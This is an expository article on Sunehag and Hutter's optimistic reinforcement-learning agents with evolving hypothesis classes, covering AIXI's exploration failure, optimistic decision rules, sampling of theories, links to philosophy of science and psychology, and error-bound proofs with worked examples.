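# Sunehag and Hutter's learning agents with evolving hypothesis classes

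## Universal agents before 2013: AIXI, its cost and its lack of exploration

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to collect reward in an unknown environment. Researchers usually assume that the environment has a small set of recurring states, so the agent can visit each one many times and learn what works there. General reinforcement learning drops this assumption, so what happens next may depend on everything that has happened so far, and a situation may never recur.

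*Learning Agents with Evolving Hypothesis Classes*, a 2013 conference paper by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that works with a few explicit theories of its world at a time and keeps generating new ones. Sunehag and Hutter proposed it in response to difficulties with AIXI, an earlier agent that weighs every computable theory at once.

Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University in Canberra, introduced AIXI in 2000 and published a book about it in 2005. Sunehag worked with him there and had moved to Google DeepMind in London by 2015, when they published *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*. This long article combines and extends their conference papers from 2011 to 2014.

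### The setting

At each step, the agent performs an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The full record of actions, observations and rewards is the history, h. An environment, ν, is a rule that gives the next observation and reward (or their probabilities) for every history and action. A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action for every history. Since a policy determines all of the agent's actions, "agent" and "policy" are mathematically equivalent.

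The value of a policy in an environment, starting from history h, is the expected sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ below 1:

V(π, ν | h) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps after the next one counts for about a third as much as the next one, and no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The hypothesis class is the set of environments that the agent considers possible. The agent does not know which environment is the true one, μ. The textbook example of an environment is the Markov decision process, a special case in which the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action.

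### AIXI

An agent that knew the true environment μ would only have to plan. Hutter's agent does not know μ, so it takes a Bayesian approach. It gives every environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν), combines the environments into a single mixture ξ, and plans as if ξ were the true environment.

ξ = Σ w(ν) · ν

AIXI's policy = the π that maximises V(π, ξ)

In the best-known version of AIXI, the class contains every computable environment (strictly, every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below), and simpler environments get larger weights, following Occam's razor. An environment whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of about 2^(−K), so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand.

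The formula needs no separate learning rule, because conditioning ξ on the growing history multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to what the agent then saw. Environments that predicted badly lose weight relative to the others, and refuted ones drop to zero. The formula has no separate rule for exploring either. AIXI tries something unfamiliar only if its expected gain under the mixture, including the gain from what the agent might learn, is higher than that of the familiar course.

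The weights depend on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to measure program length. This choice matters little for pure prediction in the long run, but it can matter a great deal for an agent that acts. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Hutter, showed that an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

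### What it would take to run it

No computer can run AIXI. Its mixture ranges over all programs, including ones that get stuck and never produce their next output, and no general procedure can identify those. AIXI must also find the best of all policies over an unending future. Leike showed that AIXI is not even limit computable. A problem is limit computable if a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Versions of AIXI that only need to come within some ε of the best value are limit computable, but this does not make them practical to run.

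A practical agent can therefore only approximate AIXI. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues, including Hutter, presented MC-AIXI-CTW, which simplifies both the environment class and the planning. It replaces the class of all computable environments with a much smaller one built from context trees, models that predict the next symbol from a limited stretch of recent history. The context tree weighting algorithm can update the weights over this whole class efficiently. For planning, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and leaves most of them unexamined.

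Sunehag and Hutter use MC-AIXI-CTW to illustrate a side effect of the second cut. With a discount factor of 0.99999, rewards some 100,000 steps away still matter to the agent. Simulating that far ahead at every time step is infeasible, so the search stops at the end of the current episode, say one game of Pac-Man out of a thousand. This would not hurt an agent that knew the game perfectly, but it can hurt a learner a lot, because the search counts the points an experiment loses in this game and leaves out those it gains in the next 999. Veness and colleagues compensated by adding random exploratory moves, a heuristic that the Bayesian theory does not prescribe.

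### AIXI stops exploring

One might put this down to the short horizon and suppose that the ideal agent, with unlimited computing power, explores just as much as it should. Hutter had conjectured something of the kind. To state the conjecture one needs a standard of success, and Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, supply two. Let the shortfall at time t be the gap between the best value achievable from the history at t and the value of what the agent is actually going to do. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class if, in every environment of the class, the shortfall tends to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall does:

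(1/n) · Σ (best value at t − agent's value at t) → 0, summing over t = 1, …, n

A weakly optimal agent may go on making serious mistakes for ever, provided they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable environments. In 2010 the computer scientist Laurent Orseau disproved this and showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior meets the standard in that class. The key to the proof, according to Lattimore and Hutter, is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Once a familiar course of action looks better than the average outcome its remaining hypotheses predict for the alternatives, the agent keeps to it. From then on it gathers no evidence about the alternatives, so it cannot correct its estimates of them. The result surprised people because Bayesian agents are known for balancing exploration and exploitation in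 a principled way.

AIXI can't be faulted for missing the strong standard, because every agent misses it. Lattimore and Hutter's argument uses an environment with two actions: "up", which always gives a reward of ½, and "down", which gives nothing. After some time T, a strongly optimal agent must stop choosing "down" many times in a row. Consider a second environment that is identical except that, after T, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for ever. The agent never completes such a run, so it sees exactly what it saw in the first environment and keeps receiving ½. On a scale where the highest possible value is 1, its value stays at least ¼ below the optimum for the rest of time.

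Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent that attains the weak standard in every deterministic computable environment under geometric discounting, the kind used above. It resembles AIXI but adds phases of exploration that are long enough to be informative and rare enough not to spoil the average. Any agent that attains this standard must be uncomputable, as theirs is, because for any computable policy one can build a computable environment that runs a copy of the policy and rewards whatever action the policy does not take.

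Both standards are lenient because they compare the agent only with the best that is still possible from the history its own actions have led to. An agent that enters a trap, where every action is equally bad forever, therefore counts as optimal from then on.

### The optimistic decision rule

Sunehag and Hutter looked for a repair that would make the agent explore without scheduled bursts of exploration. In 2012 they proposed it in two conference papers, *Optimistic AIXI* and *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012). The agent now holds a finite set Ξ of environments and, after each history h, acts on

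the π that maximises, over all policies π and all ξ in Ξ, the value V(π, ξ | h)

The optimist finds the most promising combination of a plan and a world in which the plan would work, then takes the first step of that plan. AIXI averages over its hypotheses before maximising over plans, whereas the optimist maximises over both. If Ξ has only one member, the two rules coincide.

An example from the 2015 article shows the difference. Six states lie in a row, and the agent starts at the left end and can step left or right. The first state gives a reward of 0, and each of the next four gives −1. The sixth gives +1 at every step spent there in one possible world and −1 in the other. (The negative rewards fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but shifting and rescaling all the rewards would not change any decision.) The two worlds are equally simple to describe, so a prior based on simplicity gives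 them equal weight.

Sunehag and Hutter give no figures for the example, but they are easy to calculate for γ = 0.9. The discounted penalties in the four bad states total 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.44. If the reward at the far end is +1, staying there forever is worth 0.9⁴/(1 − 0.9) = 6.56 when discounted to the start, a net gain of 3.12. If the reward is −1, the agent's best option is to turn round at once, and it collects nine penalties in all before it gets home, for a discounted total of −6.13.

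| Plan | Far end pays +1 | Far end pays −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk right, return if disappointed | +3.12 | −6.13 | −1.50 |

The Bayesian agent compares 0 with −1.50 and stays at the start. It would need to give the good world a weight of about two thirds before it set out. The optimist compares 0 with 3.12 and goes. (The printed example swaps the labels of the two worlds in one passage; it makes sense only if walking pays in the +1 world.)

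Staying is the right choice given the Bayesian's beliefs, because at even odds the walk is a bad bet. If the far end is bad, the optimist loses about 6.1 once, learns which world it is in, goes home and never sets out again, so its average shortfall tends to zero. If the far end is good, the Bayesian forgoes 3.12 at every step, so its average shortfall never shrinks. Two hypotheses with positive weight are enough to produce this failure, so the vast size of AIXI's hypothesis class does not cause it.

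Whether an agent makes the walk also depends on its patience, γ. With equal weights, the Bayesian agent will walk if γ exceeds about 0.93, while the optimist needs only about 0.84. A designer can also get the Bayesian agent to walk by adding a third, invented world with a large reward at the far end, which raises the average. Sunehag and Hutter mention this device, which works by making the mixture itself optimistic.

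An optimistic agent also explores more selectively than one that explores for its own sake. Suppose one option will return between 0 and 0.3, and another between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent in a phase of pure exploration may try the first because it is more uncertain, although its best case is worse than the second's worst case. An optimistic agent never tries it. If there is a third option that will return between 0.2 and 0.85, the optimistic agent chooses it over both, whereas an agent that maximised expected return under a uniform belief would still choose the second. The optimistic agent explores to find out whether an option is as good as it might be, and doesn't try bad options just to learn exactly how bad they are.

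### Bets and rationality

Classical decision theory would call that last choice irrational. Sunehag and Hutter accept this and ask which of the classical axioms has to go. Their starting point is a set of axioms from their 2011 paper *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*. An agent is about to see one of m possible symbols, and a bet is a list of m payoffs, one for each symbol. A strictly rational agent satisfies four conditions:

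- It accepts or rejects every bet.
- It accepts a bet exactly when it rejects the reverse bet, the one with all payoffs negated.
- If it accepts two bets, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiple of either.
- It accepts, and does not reject, any bet that is sure to win.

These conditions imply that the agent behaves as if it had one probability for each symbol. In the proof, each bet is a point in m-dimensional space. The conditions force the accepted bets to fill exactly one side of a flat boundary through the origin, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary, suitably scaled, is the list of probabilities. The agent accepts bets with positive expected payoff and rejects bets with negative expected payoff. Extending this result from single bets to whole policies gives a Bayesian agent of AIXI's form.

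The optimistic version loosens the second condition. If the agent rejects a bet, it must still accept the reverse, but it may now accept both. The remaining conditions now apply to rejected bets, so the agent must also reject sums and multiples of rejected bets, and any bet that is sure to lose. The result is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent accepts a bet if any distribution in the set favours it.

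An agent whose set contains both a 40% and a 60% chance of heads for a coin will bet on heads at even odds because of the second figure, and on tails because of the first. It will accept either bet even if it stands to win 1 or lose 1.1, since the expected gain under the favourable figure is still 0.16. The classical objection is that an agent that took both bets on the same toss would lose 0.1 whatever happened. Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent acting in a sequence takes one bet at a time, so nobody can combine the two bets against it. Their stronger argument is that if the agent sees the outcome only when it accepts the bet, then accepting is the only way to learn, and what it learns early can raise its earnings later. This reply assumes that more choices will follow, so there is little reason to adopt the looser axiom for a single choice.

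Economists had used sets of distributions to model caution since Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's work in 1989. In their model, the decision-maker judges each option by the least favourable distribution in the set. Such caution suits someone who only has to predict, but Sunehag and Hutter's agent has to act to learn anything, so they reversed the rule and had it judge each option by the most favourable distribution.

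In *Optimistic AIXI* the members of Ξ are priors. Each is a complete mixture like AIXI's own, perhaps built on a different reference machine. A designer who cannot decide which of several programming languages is the natural one can include them all, which makes the choice of prior less arbitrary, but still somewhat arbitrary. The companion paper applies the same formula to single hypotheses. Its agent chooses among finitely many concrete environments, assumes that one of them is the true one, and discards those that its experience rules out. This agent never has to sum over all programs, but someone must supply the list of environments.

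## The 2013 paper: acting on a few explicit theories drawn from a larger implicit belief

An optimistic agent chooses among environments that someone has listed for it. In their 2013 paper, Sunehag and Hutter consider an agent that has to come up with its own list. They presented the ten-page paper at that year's conference on artificial general intelligence in Beijing.

Sunehag and Hutter begin by writing that an ideal Bayesian agent, which gives weight to every hypothesis, resolves most of the problems about induction that philosophers of science discuss. Hutter had argued this in his 2007 paper *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. One such problem is how observations can ever support a universal law. Suppose a scientist spreads her belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens. The hypothesis that all ravens are black then has a probability of zero, and no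 number of black ravens can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability. The universal class avoids this problem because it contains a short program that predicts every raven will be black, and that program has a positive weight from the start.

Another is the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain, and in 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity predicts the drift. Physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But a Bayesian who is already certain of a fact can't raise the probability of anything by learning it again. The ideal agent avoids the problem because it gave general relativity a weight before it saw any data about Mercury.

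Both solutions require the agent to have every theory in advance. Nineteenth-century astronomers hadn't thought of general relativity, so they couldn't give it even a small weight, and some of them went looking for an undiscovered planet. In the 2013 paper, Sunehag and Hutter object that the ideal agents are impractical and also a poor model of how real science works.

### A belief that exists only as a process

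Sunehag and Hutter's agent has beliefs about all possible hypotheses, but they are implicit in the process it uses to generate hypotheses. The more readily the process produces a hypothesis, the more strongly the agent believes it.

Suppose a computer flips a fair coin repeatedly and reads the results as a program, in a language where every program marks its own end. Any program of K bits turns up with probability 2^(−K), which is roughly the weight that AIXI's prior gives it. The coin and the computer together amount to an implicit belief about every computable world, although nobody has calculated any of the weights. Icard's *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* examines a similar idea about the brain, that people's probabilities are the tendencies of an internal model to produce some possibilities more often than others.

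The agent draws a small set of explicit theories from the process and bases its decision on those alone. As the history grows, it can drop theories and generate others.

In 2015 Sunehag and Hutter turned this division of labour into a formal definition. A hypothesis-generating function G takes the history h and returns a finite set of environments, and a decision function f takes that set and returns an action:

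action = f(G(h))

The decision function does not take the history as input, so the history affects the action only through which environments are in the set and what each of them now predicts. A designer can also define G step by step, with a rule that computes the next set from the previous set and the new history.

The 2015 definition is broader than the 2013 idea because G need not be based on a belief. One of its examples is model-based interval estimation, an earlier method for Markov decision processes. It calculates confidence intervals from the history and keeps every process whose transition probabilities fall inside them. None of the examples given with the definition draws its set at random, so sampling, which was central in 2013, is now one option among several. The 2013 abstract contains no theorem. Sunehag and Hutter had proved optimality results in 2012 for classes fixed in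 advance, and they published results for growing classes in the 2015 article.

### How to act on a few theories

The 2013 paper cites two earlier methods for acting on sampled theories. In the simpler one, which Malcolm Strens proposed in 2000, the agent draws one hypothesis with a probability equal to that hypothesis's current weight, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again.

Keeping the same hypothesis for a while matters. In the six-state walk described earlier, with even odds on the two worlds, an agent that drew a new hypothesis at every step would go right half the time. It would have a 1 in 32 chance of walking straight to the far end, and would spend much of its time wandering and incurring penalties. An agent that keeps one hypothesis for the whole walk either goes all the way or stays where it started.

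John Asmuth and colleagues' Best of Sampled Set algorithm, or BOSS (2009), samples several hypotheses and merges them into one world, where every action in every state has whichever of the sampled effects is best for the agent. Suppose the agent must pass through two doors to reach a goal. One sampled hypothesis has the first door open and the second locked, and another has the reverse. The agent can't reach the goal under either hypothesis, but it can in the merged world, so it tries the doors. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic rule would not make the agent try them, because the rule has to pick one whole hypothesis from the set. BOSS is therefore more optimistic than their rule. BOSS works only for Markov decision processes, where the hypotheses share a set of states and can be merged state by state.

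An invented example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Theories A, B and C have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the agent considers only the next reward. Action x gives a reward of 0.5 under all three theories. Action y gives 0.4 under A, 0.9 under B and 0.1 under C.

| Rule | Chance of choosing y | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average all three theories by weight | 0 | 0.500 |
| Draw one theory and trust it | 0.200 | 0.494 |
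| Draw three and average them | 0.398 | 0.488 |
| Draw three and trust the most promising | 0.488 | 0.485 |

An agent using the full mixture values y at 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.47, so it picks x. An agent that draws one theory picks y only if it draws B. The optimist picks y if at least one of its three independent draws is B, which has probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488.

Judged by the full weights, the optimist gives up 0.015 in expected reward per decision, but it finds out about y. If B is true, the mixture agent never discovers it, because it keeps choosing x, which gives the same reward under every theory. On average, the agent that draws one theory tries y for the first time on its fifth decision, and the optimist on about its second.

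A Bayesian agent that planned further ahead would not need optimism here. If trying y once reveals the true theory, an agent that counts the next two rewards expects 1.05 from trying y first and 1.00 from choosing x twice. Optimism makes up for planning that the agent lacks the resources to do, and Sunehag and Hutter also defend it this way in 2015.

Averaging three draws also produces a good deal of exploration, but only because three draws estimate the weights poorly. With enough draws, the average settles near 0.47 and the agent stops choosing y. The optimist instead chooses y more often as the number of draws grows, and with ten draws it chooses y 89% of the time.

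An agent that was optimistic over all computable environments would find every action equally promising, and no experience could change that. Whatever the agent has seen and whatever it does next, some computable environment is consistent with the whole history and gives the maximum reward forever afterwards. The optimistic rule therefore needs a limited set of environments, even with unlimited computing power.

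### What the process should generate

The paper's other question is what an ideal sampling process would be like. Bayes' rule suggests that it should produce each theory in proportion to its prior weight times the probability the theory gave to the history so far. BOSS and Strens's method both assume that the agent can draw from this distribution, called the posterior. The agent often can when the family of models is small. But if the family includes all programs, the coin-flipping computer would have to discard nearly everything it produced, and a correct theory 50 bits long would turn up about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

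Markov chain Monte Carlo, which the paper also cites, avoids starting from scratch each time. The agent holds one theory, proposes a small change to it, and compares the weights of the old and new versions. In the simplest form, it always accepts a theory with a higher weight, and accepts one with a lower weight with probability equal to the new weight divided by the old. In the example, it would accept a move from B to A every time, and a move from A to B with probability 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. In the long run, the agent holds A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. The method uses only ratios of weights, so the agent doesn't have to add up the weights of all theories.

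This suits the idea of an implicit belief very well, but the long-run result can take a very long time to reach. Each theory resembles the one before it, so if a better theory differs from the current one in many places, every path to it may lead through much worse theories. The agent must also calculate the probability each theory assigned to the history, which is impossible in general when theories are arbitrary programs.

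The references also include work on evolutionary search by Ingo Rechenberg and John Holland. An evolutionary method keeps a population of candidates, alters and recombines them, and retains those that do best. Recombination can make larger jumps than a chain of small edits. But a theory's share of the population need not match its posterior weight, because a successful theory can fill the population with near copies of itself.

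Exact posterior sampling has a milder form of the same fault. Three independent draws from A, B and C contain only 1.7 different theories on average, and about a third of the time all three are A. The repeats help an agent that averages, because they carry information about the weights, but they don't help an optimist, whose choice depends only on the most promising theory in the set. An optimist would do better with three different theories, provided they were all plausible, so the ideal sampling process depends on the agent's decision rule.

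The language in which the agent writes its theories also matters, since a process that favours short programs will favour whatever the language makes short. In *Intelligence as Inference or Forcing Occam on the World*, Sunehag and Hutter (2014) propose learning the language. They treat Occam's razor as an instruction to find a reference machine on which good policies and the environment itself have short programs, rather than as a claim about the world. Their iterative procedure generalises expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between two estimates and uses each to improve the other.

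Programmers do something similar when they name a useful routine. If a 200-bit routine gets a 10-bit name, every program that uses the routine once becomes 190 bits shorter, and a random generator becomes 2¹⁹⁰ times as likely to produce it. But short codes are limited, so a language that shortens some theories must lengthen others. An agent that tailors its language to theories that worked before will find it harder to think of one unlike any of them.

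### Unconceived theories and scientific revolutions

That risk is close to the subject of Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), one of the philosophical works the paper cites. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported just as well as the ones they accepted, and that today's scientists are probably in the same position. According to their abstract, Sunehag and Hutter also discuss topics in philosophy of science and cognitive science from the perspective of their framework.

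The ideal Bayesian agent already considers every computable theory, so it cannot represent Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives, but an agent that draws its theories from a generating process can. If each draw has a one in a thousand chance of producing a certain theory, there is a 37% chance that the theory is still missing after a thousand draws. But this explains a particular failure only if we know something about the process beforehand. For example, calling general relativity "hard to generate" because nobody generated it before Einstein only redescribes the history.

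Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, also in the list, is a better fit. Kuhn observed that scientists who find anomalies in a theory give it up only when they have another to replace it. Suppose an agent's only theory gave each of its last 20 observations a probability of 0.5. A new theory would have given each of them 0.8, but it is ten bits longer, so the prior odds are about 1,000 to 1 against it. An ideal Bayesian would favour the new theory from the fifteenth observation. An agent that hasn't generated it keeps all its confidence in the old one. If the agent generates the new theory after the twentieth observation, the odds are immediately about 12 to 1 in its favour.

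Abrupt change follows from using a small set of explicit theories, without any special assumption about scientists' psychology. Kuhn also held that a revolution changes what scientists count as evidence and what their terms mean. The calculation leaves this out because it scores both theories on the same observations.

It also brings back the problem of old evidence, since the agent judges the new theory on data it already had. The length penalty limits how much an agent can gain by inventing a theory to fit that data. A theory that memorises 20 yes-or-no observations gains a factor of 2²⁰ over a theory of coin flips, but it needs about 20 extra bits to store them, which reduces its weight by about the same factor.

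None of this helps if the true theory never enters the set. *Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents*, a 2024 conference paper, investigates when agents without the true theory still reach sufficiently accurate beliefs, and draws on the philosophical literature on predicting facts not yet known.

### Human biases

Some of the psychological works in the reference list model human thought as Bayesian inference, and others describe how people depart from that ideal. Of these departures, the framework most easily explains hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. An agent that replaces its theories and keeps no copy of the old set would do the same. After y yields 0.9, only theory B survives, so an agent asked what it should have expected of y can only consult B and answer 0.9. The full Bayesian agent could go back to its prior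 and recover the figure of 0.47. If this account is right, the bias should be stronger when people find a new explanation for the outcome than when it remains a mystery, which can be tested.

Conservatism is harder for the framework to explain. Ward Edwards described experiments in which people learn that a bag contains either 70% red chips and 30% blue, or the reverse. After a draw of eight red chips and four blue, the probability of the mostly red bag is 97%, but people typically say between 70% and 80%. People are told both hypotheses, so nothing is missing from the set. Sampling alone doesn't produce the error either, because if many people each drew a few hypotheses from the correct posterior, their average answer would still be 97%. A Markov chain that starts from the prior and stops too early would give conservative answers, but without this extra assumption about the sampler, the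 framework predicts no conservatism in this experiment.

People may also resist evidence for reasons unrelated to considering only a limited set of theories. *How to Never Be Wrong* (Gershman, 2019) analyses how people use auxiliary hypotheses to protect a central belief. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory and inferred an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. A Bayesian agent can rationally do the same if it trusts the central theory more than the auxiliary assumptions.

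Neil Weinstein's 1980 study of unrealistic optimism found that students rated their own chances of good events as above average and of bad events as below average. An optimistic agent seems similar, but the optimistic rule determines which hypothesis the agent acts on, and it leads to biased forecasts only if people report that hypothesis as their belief. The rule also doesn't cover comparisons with classmates, which is what Weinstein measured.

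Ordinary Bayesian models offer a competing explanation. Stankevicius, Huys and colleagues (2014), in *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward*, tested people who were learning which visual targets brought rewards. The more optimistic participants behaved as if they had started with a higher estimate of the chance of reward, and the effect faded as they gained experience. The effect of an optimistic rule would also fade as the agent refuted its more optimistic hypotheses, so the result does not favour either account.

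Another 2014 paper, *A bounded rationality account of wishful thinking*, models a decision-maker that looks only a limited number of steps ahead, and explores whether overrating good outcomes could improve its decisions. This resembles Sunehag and Hutter's argument about short horizons. But overrating good outcomes doesn't always help. *A computational account optimism and pessimism as means of self control* (Rosenberg, 2024) reports simulations in which agents in one setting learned to focus on good outcomes, took more risks and did better. When each further gain was worth more than the last, they learned a pessimistic bias instead.

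Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018) argue that Bayesian models of the mind are no simpler, more unifying or more rational than the alternatives, and that the models' success gives little reason to think the brain works that way. The same caution applies to a framework that can fit many biases through the choice of a sampler.

*A Dual Process Theory of Optimistic Cognition*, another 2014 paper by Sunehag and Hutter, studies optimism using psychologists' division of thought into a fast, intuitive process and a slow, deliberate one. The abstract relies on the claim that only depressed people are realistic, which psychologists dispute, but the paper's main argument doesn't need it. Suppose an agent acts on a hypothesis that predicts at least as much reward as the best policy could actually obtain. If the predicted rewards arrive, the agent does as well as it could have done, even if the hypothesis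 is wrong about everything the agent left untried. If they don't, the agent learns that the hypothesis is false and can drop it.

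## Proofs for optimistic agents, from a fixed list of hypotheses to a growing one

It is hard to prove anything about an agent that invents its own theories, because the agent may find the right one late or never. In 2012 Sunehag and Hutter began with an easier case, in which the agent starts with a finite list of environments that includes the true one. Each environment is deterministic, meaning it gives exactly one observation and reward for every history and action.

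### Following a hypothesis until it fails

The agent's algorithm is short:

1. Among the environments still on the list, find the policy and environment that together promise the highest value.
2. Follow that policy. After every step, delete each environment whose prediction was wrong.
3. As soon as the chosen environment has gone, return to step 1.

Sunehag and Hutter proved that, whichever listed environment is the true one, there is a time after which this agent acts optimally at every step. The list is finite, so the deletions must end at some point. From then on the agent follows a hypothesis, ν*, that its experience never contradicts, so it receives exactly the rewards that ν* promised. The true environment μ is still on the list, because it never makes a wrong prediction, and the agent chose ν* for having the highest promise of all. Therefore

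agent's value in μ = value promised by ν* ≥ best value achievable in μ

and since no agent can beat the best achievable value, the two sides are equal.

The hypothesis may still be false. Suppose the agent believes that the left lever always pays 0.8 and the right one 0.3, when in fact the right lever pays 0.6. The agent keeps pulling the left lever and never discovers its mistake, but it loses no reward. If the right lever really paid 0.9, the hypothesis matching the true environment would have predicted 0.9 from the start, so the agent would have tried that lever before settling on the left.

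The proof also requires the leading hypothesis to keep its lead for as long as its predictions come true. If another hypothesis still on the list predicted more reward from tomorrow onwards, it would have to agree with the leader about today's reward, since today's observations did not rule it out. Under that hypothesis, a plan to take the same action today and switch to a different course tomorrow would already have had the higher predicted total this morning, so the agent would have chosen that plan instead. The argument relies on geometric discounting, under which the relative weight of two future rewards stays the same as they draw nearer.

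Lattimore and Hutter's example with "up" and "down" ruled out this kind of success for the class of all computable environments. But their argument relies on having, for every time T, an environment that behaves normally until T and then changes, and a finite list can't contain one for every T. The theorem doesn't establish when the agent will make its last mistake. Two environments may agree for a million steps and then differ, so the agent never knows whether it has finished learning.

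### Counting the mistakes

It is possible to limit how many mistakes the agent makes, even without knowing when. An ε-error is a time step at which the agent's value is more than ε below the best achievable from that history. In 2015 Sunehag and Hutter gave this bound:

number of ε-errors ≤ (number of environments − 1) × −ln(ε(1 − γ)) / (1 − γ)

The second factor is roughly how many steps ahead matter to the agent. Rewards more than ℓ steps away can add at most γ^ℓ/(1 − γ) to the value, which is no more than ε once ℓ is as large as that factor. If the next ℓ steps don't contradict the current hypothesis, the agent collects all but ε of the value the hypothesis predicts, so it isn't making an ε-error. Errors can therefore occur only in the last ℓ steps before a contradiction. Each contradiction removes at least one false environment and never removes the true one.

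With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the highest possible value, the second factor is 46.05. On a list of ten environments, nine can be ruled out, so the agent makes at most 414 errors. The 2012 version of the bound counted all ten and gave 460. The bound is looser for a more patient agent, rising to 4,144 errors when γ = 0.99 and ε is still 1% of the maximum.

A lock with a four-digit code illustrates why the bound has to grow in proportion to the length of the list. There are 10,000 possible environments, one for each code, and a failed attempt rules out only one of them. Trying the codes in a clever order doesn't help. The bound is as good as one can expect for a list of this kind, but it is useless for a list of a few billion environments.

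### Laws

Most worlds are more informative than the lock because a single observation can refute many hypotheses. Sunehag and Hutter introduced laws to account for this. A law is a partial hypothesis that predicts only some features of the next observation, given a history and an action. The reward counts as a feature.

A set of laws makes up an environment if, for every history and action, at least one law predicts each feature and no two laws contradict each other. The second condition ensures that a wrong prediction refutes the law that made it and every environment that uses that law. If two laws could disagree and a further rule chose between them, a wrong prediction would count only against that combination of laws and rule.

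The error bound keeps its form, but the first factor becomes the number of laws minus the smallest number of laws that make up an environment. In Sunehag and Hutter's example, an observation consists of binary features that never change. With ten features there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 environments but only 20 laws, one for each value of each feature, and an environment needs ten of them. The bound falls from 47,110 errors to 460. The example only illustrates the counting, because if the reward is one of the features and never changes whatever the agent does, no action can be a mistake.

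Counting laws instead of environments greatly lowers the error bound in a Markov decision process. Suppose there are six states and two actions, and the agent knows each state's reward but not where the actions lead. Each of the 12 combinations of state and action can lead to any of six states, so there are 6¹², or about 2.2 billion, environments, and the bound is about 100 billion errors. There are only 72 laws of the form "this action in this state leads to that state". Each environment consists of 12 of them, and the other 60 give a bound of 60 × 46.05, or 2,763 errors. The agent can in fact make at most 552 errors, because trying an action in a state once refutes all five wrong laws about it, which limits the agent to 12 surprises.

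Rewriting the list as laws doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because an environment is ruled out exactly when one of its laws is, so the agent has the same environments to choose from. The benefits are in the proof and in storage, since 72 laws are far easier to store than two billion environments. The agent still has to find the most promising combination of laws. Laws don't help with the lock, because each code is a law of its own. *Using Localization and Factorization to Reduce the Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, which Sunehag and Hutter presented in 2015, extends the method to environments that involve chance.

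### Letting the list grow

All these bounds assume that the truth is on the list from the start, which is just what an agent with evolving hypotheses can't assume. The division into a decision function and a hypothesis-generating function let Sunehag and Hutter relax the assumption without redesigning the agent. They used the optimistic decision function throughout and varied the hypothesis-generating function with what the designer knows:

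| What the designer assumes | What the hypothesis-generating function does |
|---|---|
| Finitely many priors, each of which gives the truth some weight | Keeps them all and updates them |
| A finite list of deterministic environments, including the truth | Deletes those that experience contradicts |
| A finite list of environments that involve chance, including the truth | Deletes those that have become implausible |
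| The truth is somewhere in an infinite list | Starts with a finite part and keeps adding |

The function always follows a principle that Sunehag and Hutter attribute to Epicurus, to keep every hypothesis that is consistent with experience. It may add environments freely but may remove one only for predicting badly, whereas the 2013 agent could drop a theory to make room for another. In the theorems about growing lists, new environments also come from a fixed order, while the 2013 agent would sample them from its generating process.

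Adding an environment can lead the agent into a fruitless experiment, because the new environment may predict more reward than any other on the list. The agent therefore needs a rule for when to add one. Sunehag and Hutter's rule uses a budget function, N(t), that grows without limit. The agent counts the steps so far at which the environments on its list gave different values for what it was about to do. If the count is below N(t), the agent adds the next environment. Otherwise, it waits for experience to resolve the existing differences.

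Theorem 45 in the 2015 article concerns deterministic environments. It assumes that the true environment has some place in the enumeration and, in its formal statement, that γ = 0, so the agent cares only about the next reward. An error is then any step at which the agent doesn't choose the action with the highest immediate reward. The theorem's main claim is that

errors up to time t ≤ disagreements up to time t + C

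where C is the number of steps before the true environment enters.

Once the true environment is on the list, the optimistic agent can't make an error at a step where the listed environments agree. All of them, including the true one, predict the same reward for the chosen action, and the agent chose that action because no listed environment predicts a higher reward for any action.

It remains to prove that the true environment enters the list. Suppose the additions stopped. The list would then be finite, and every disagreement would delete at least one environment from it, so the disagreements would stop too. But N(t) keeps growing, so it would eventually exceed the number of disagreements, and a new environment would enter. This contradicts the assumption, so the additions never stop, and every environment, including the true one, eventually enters.

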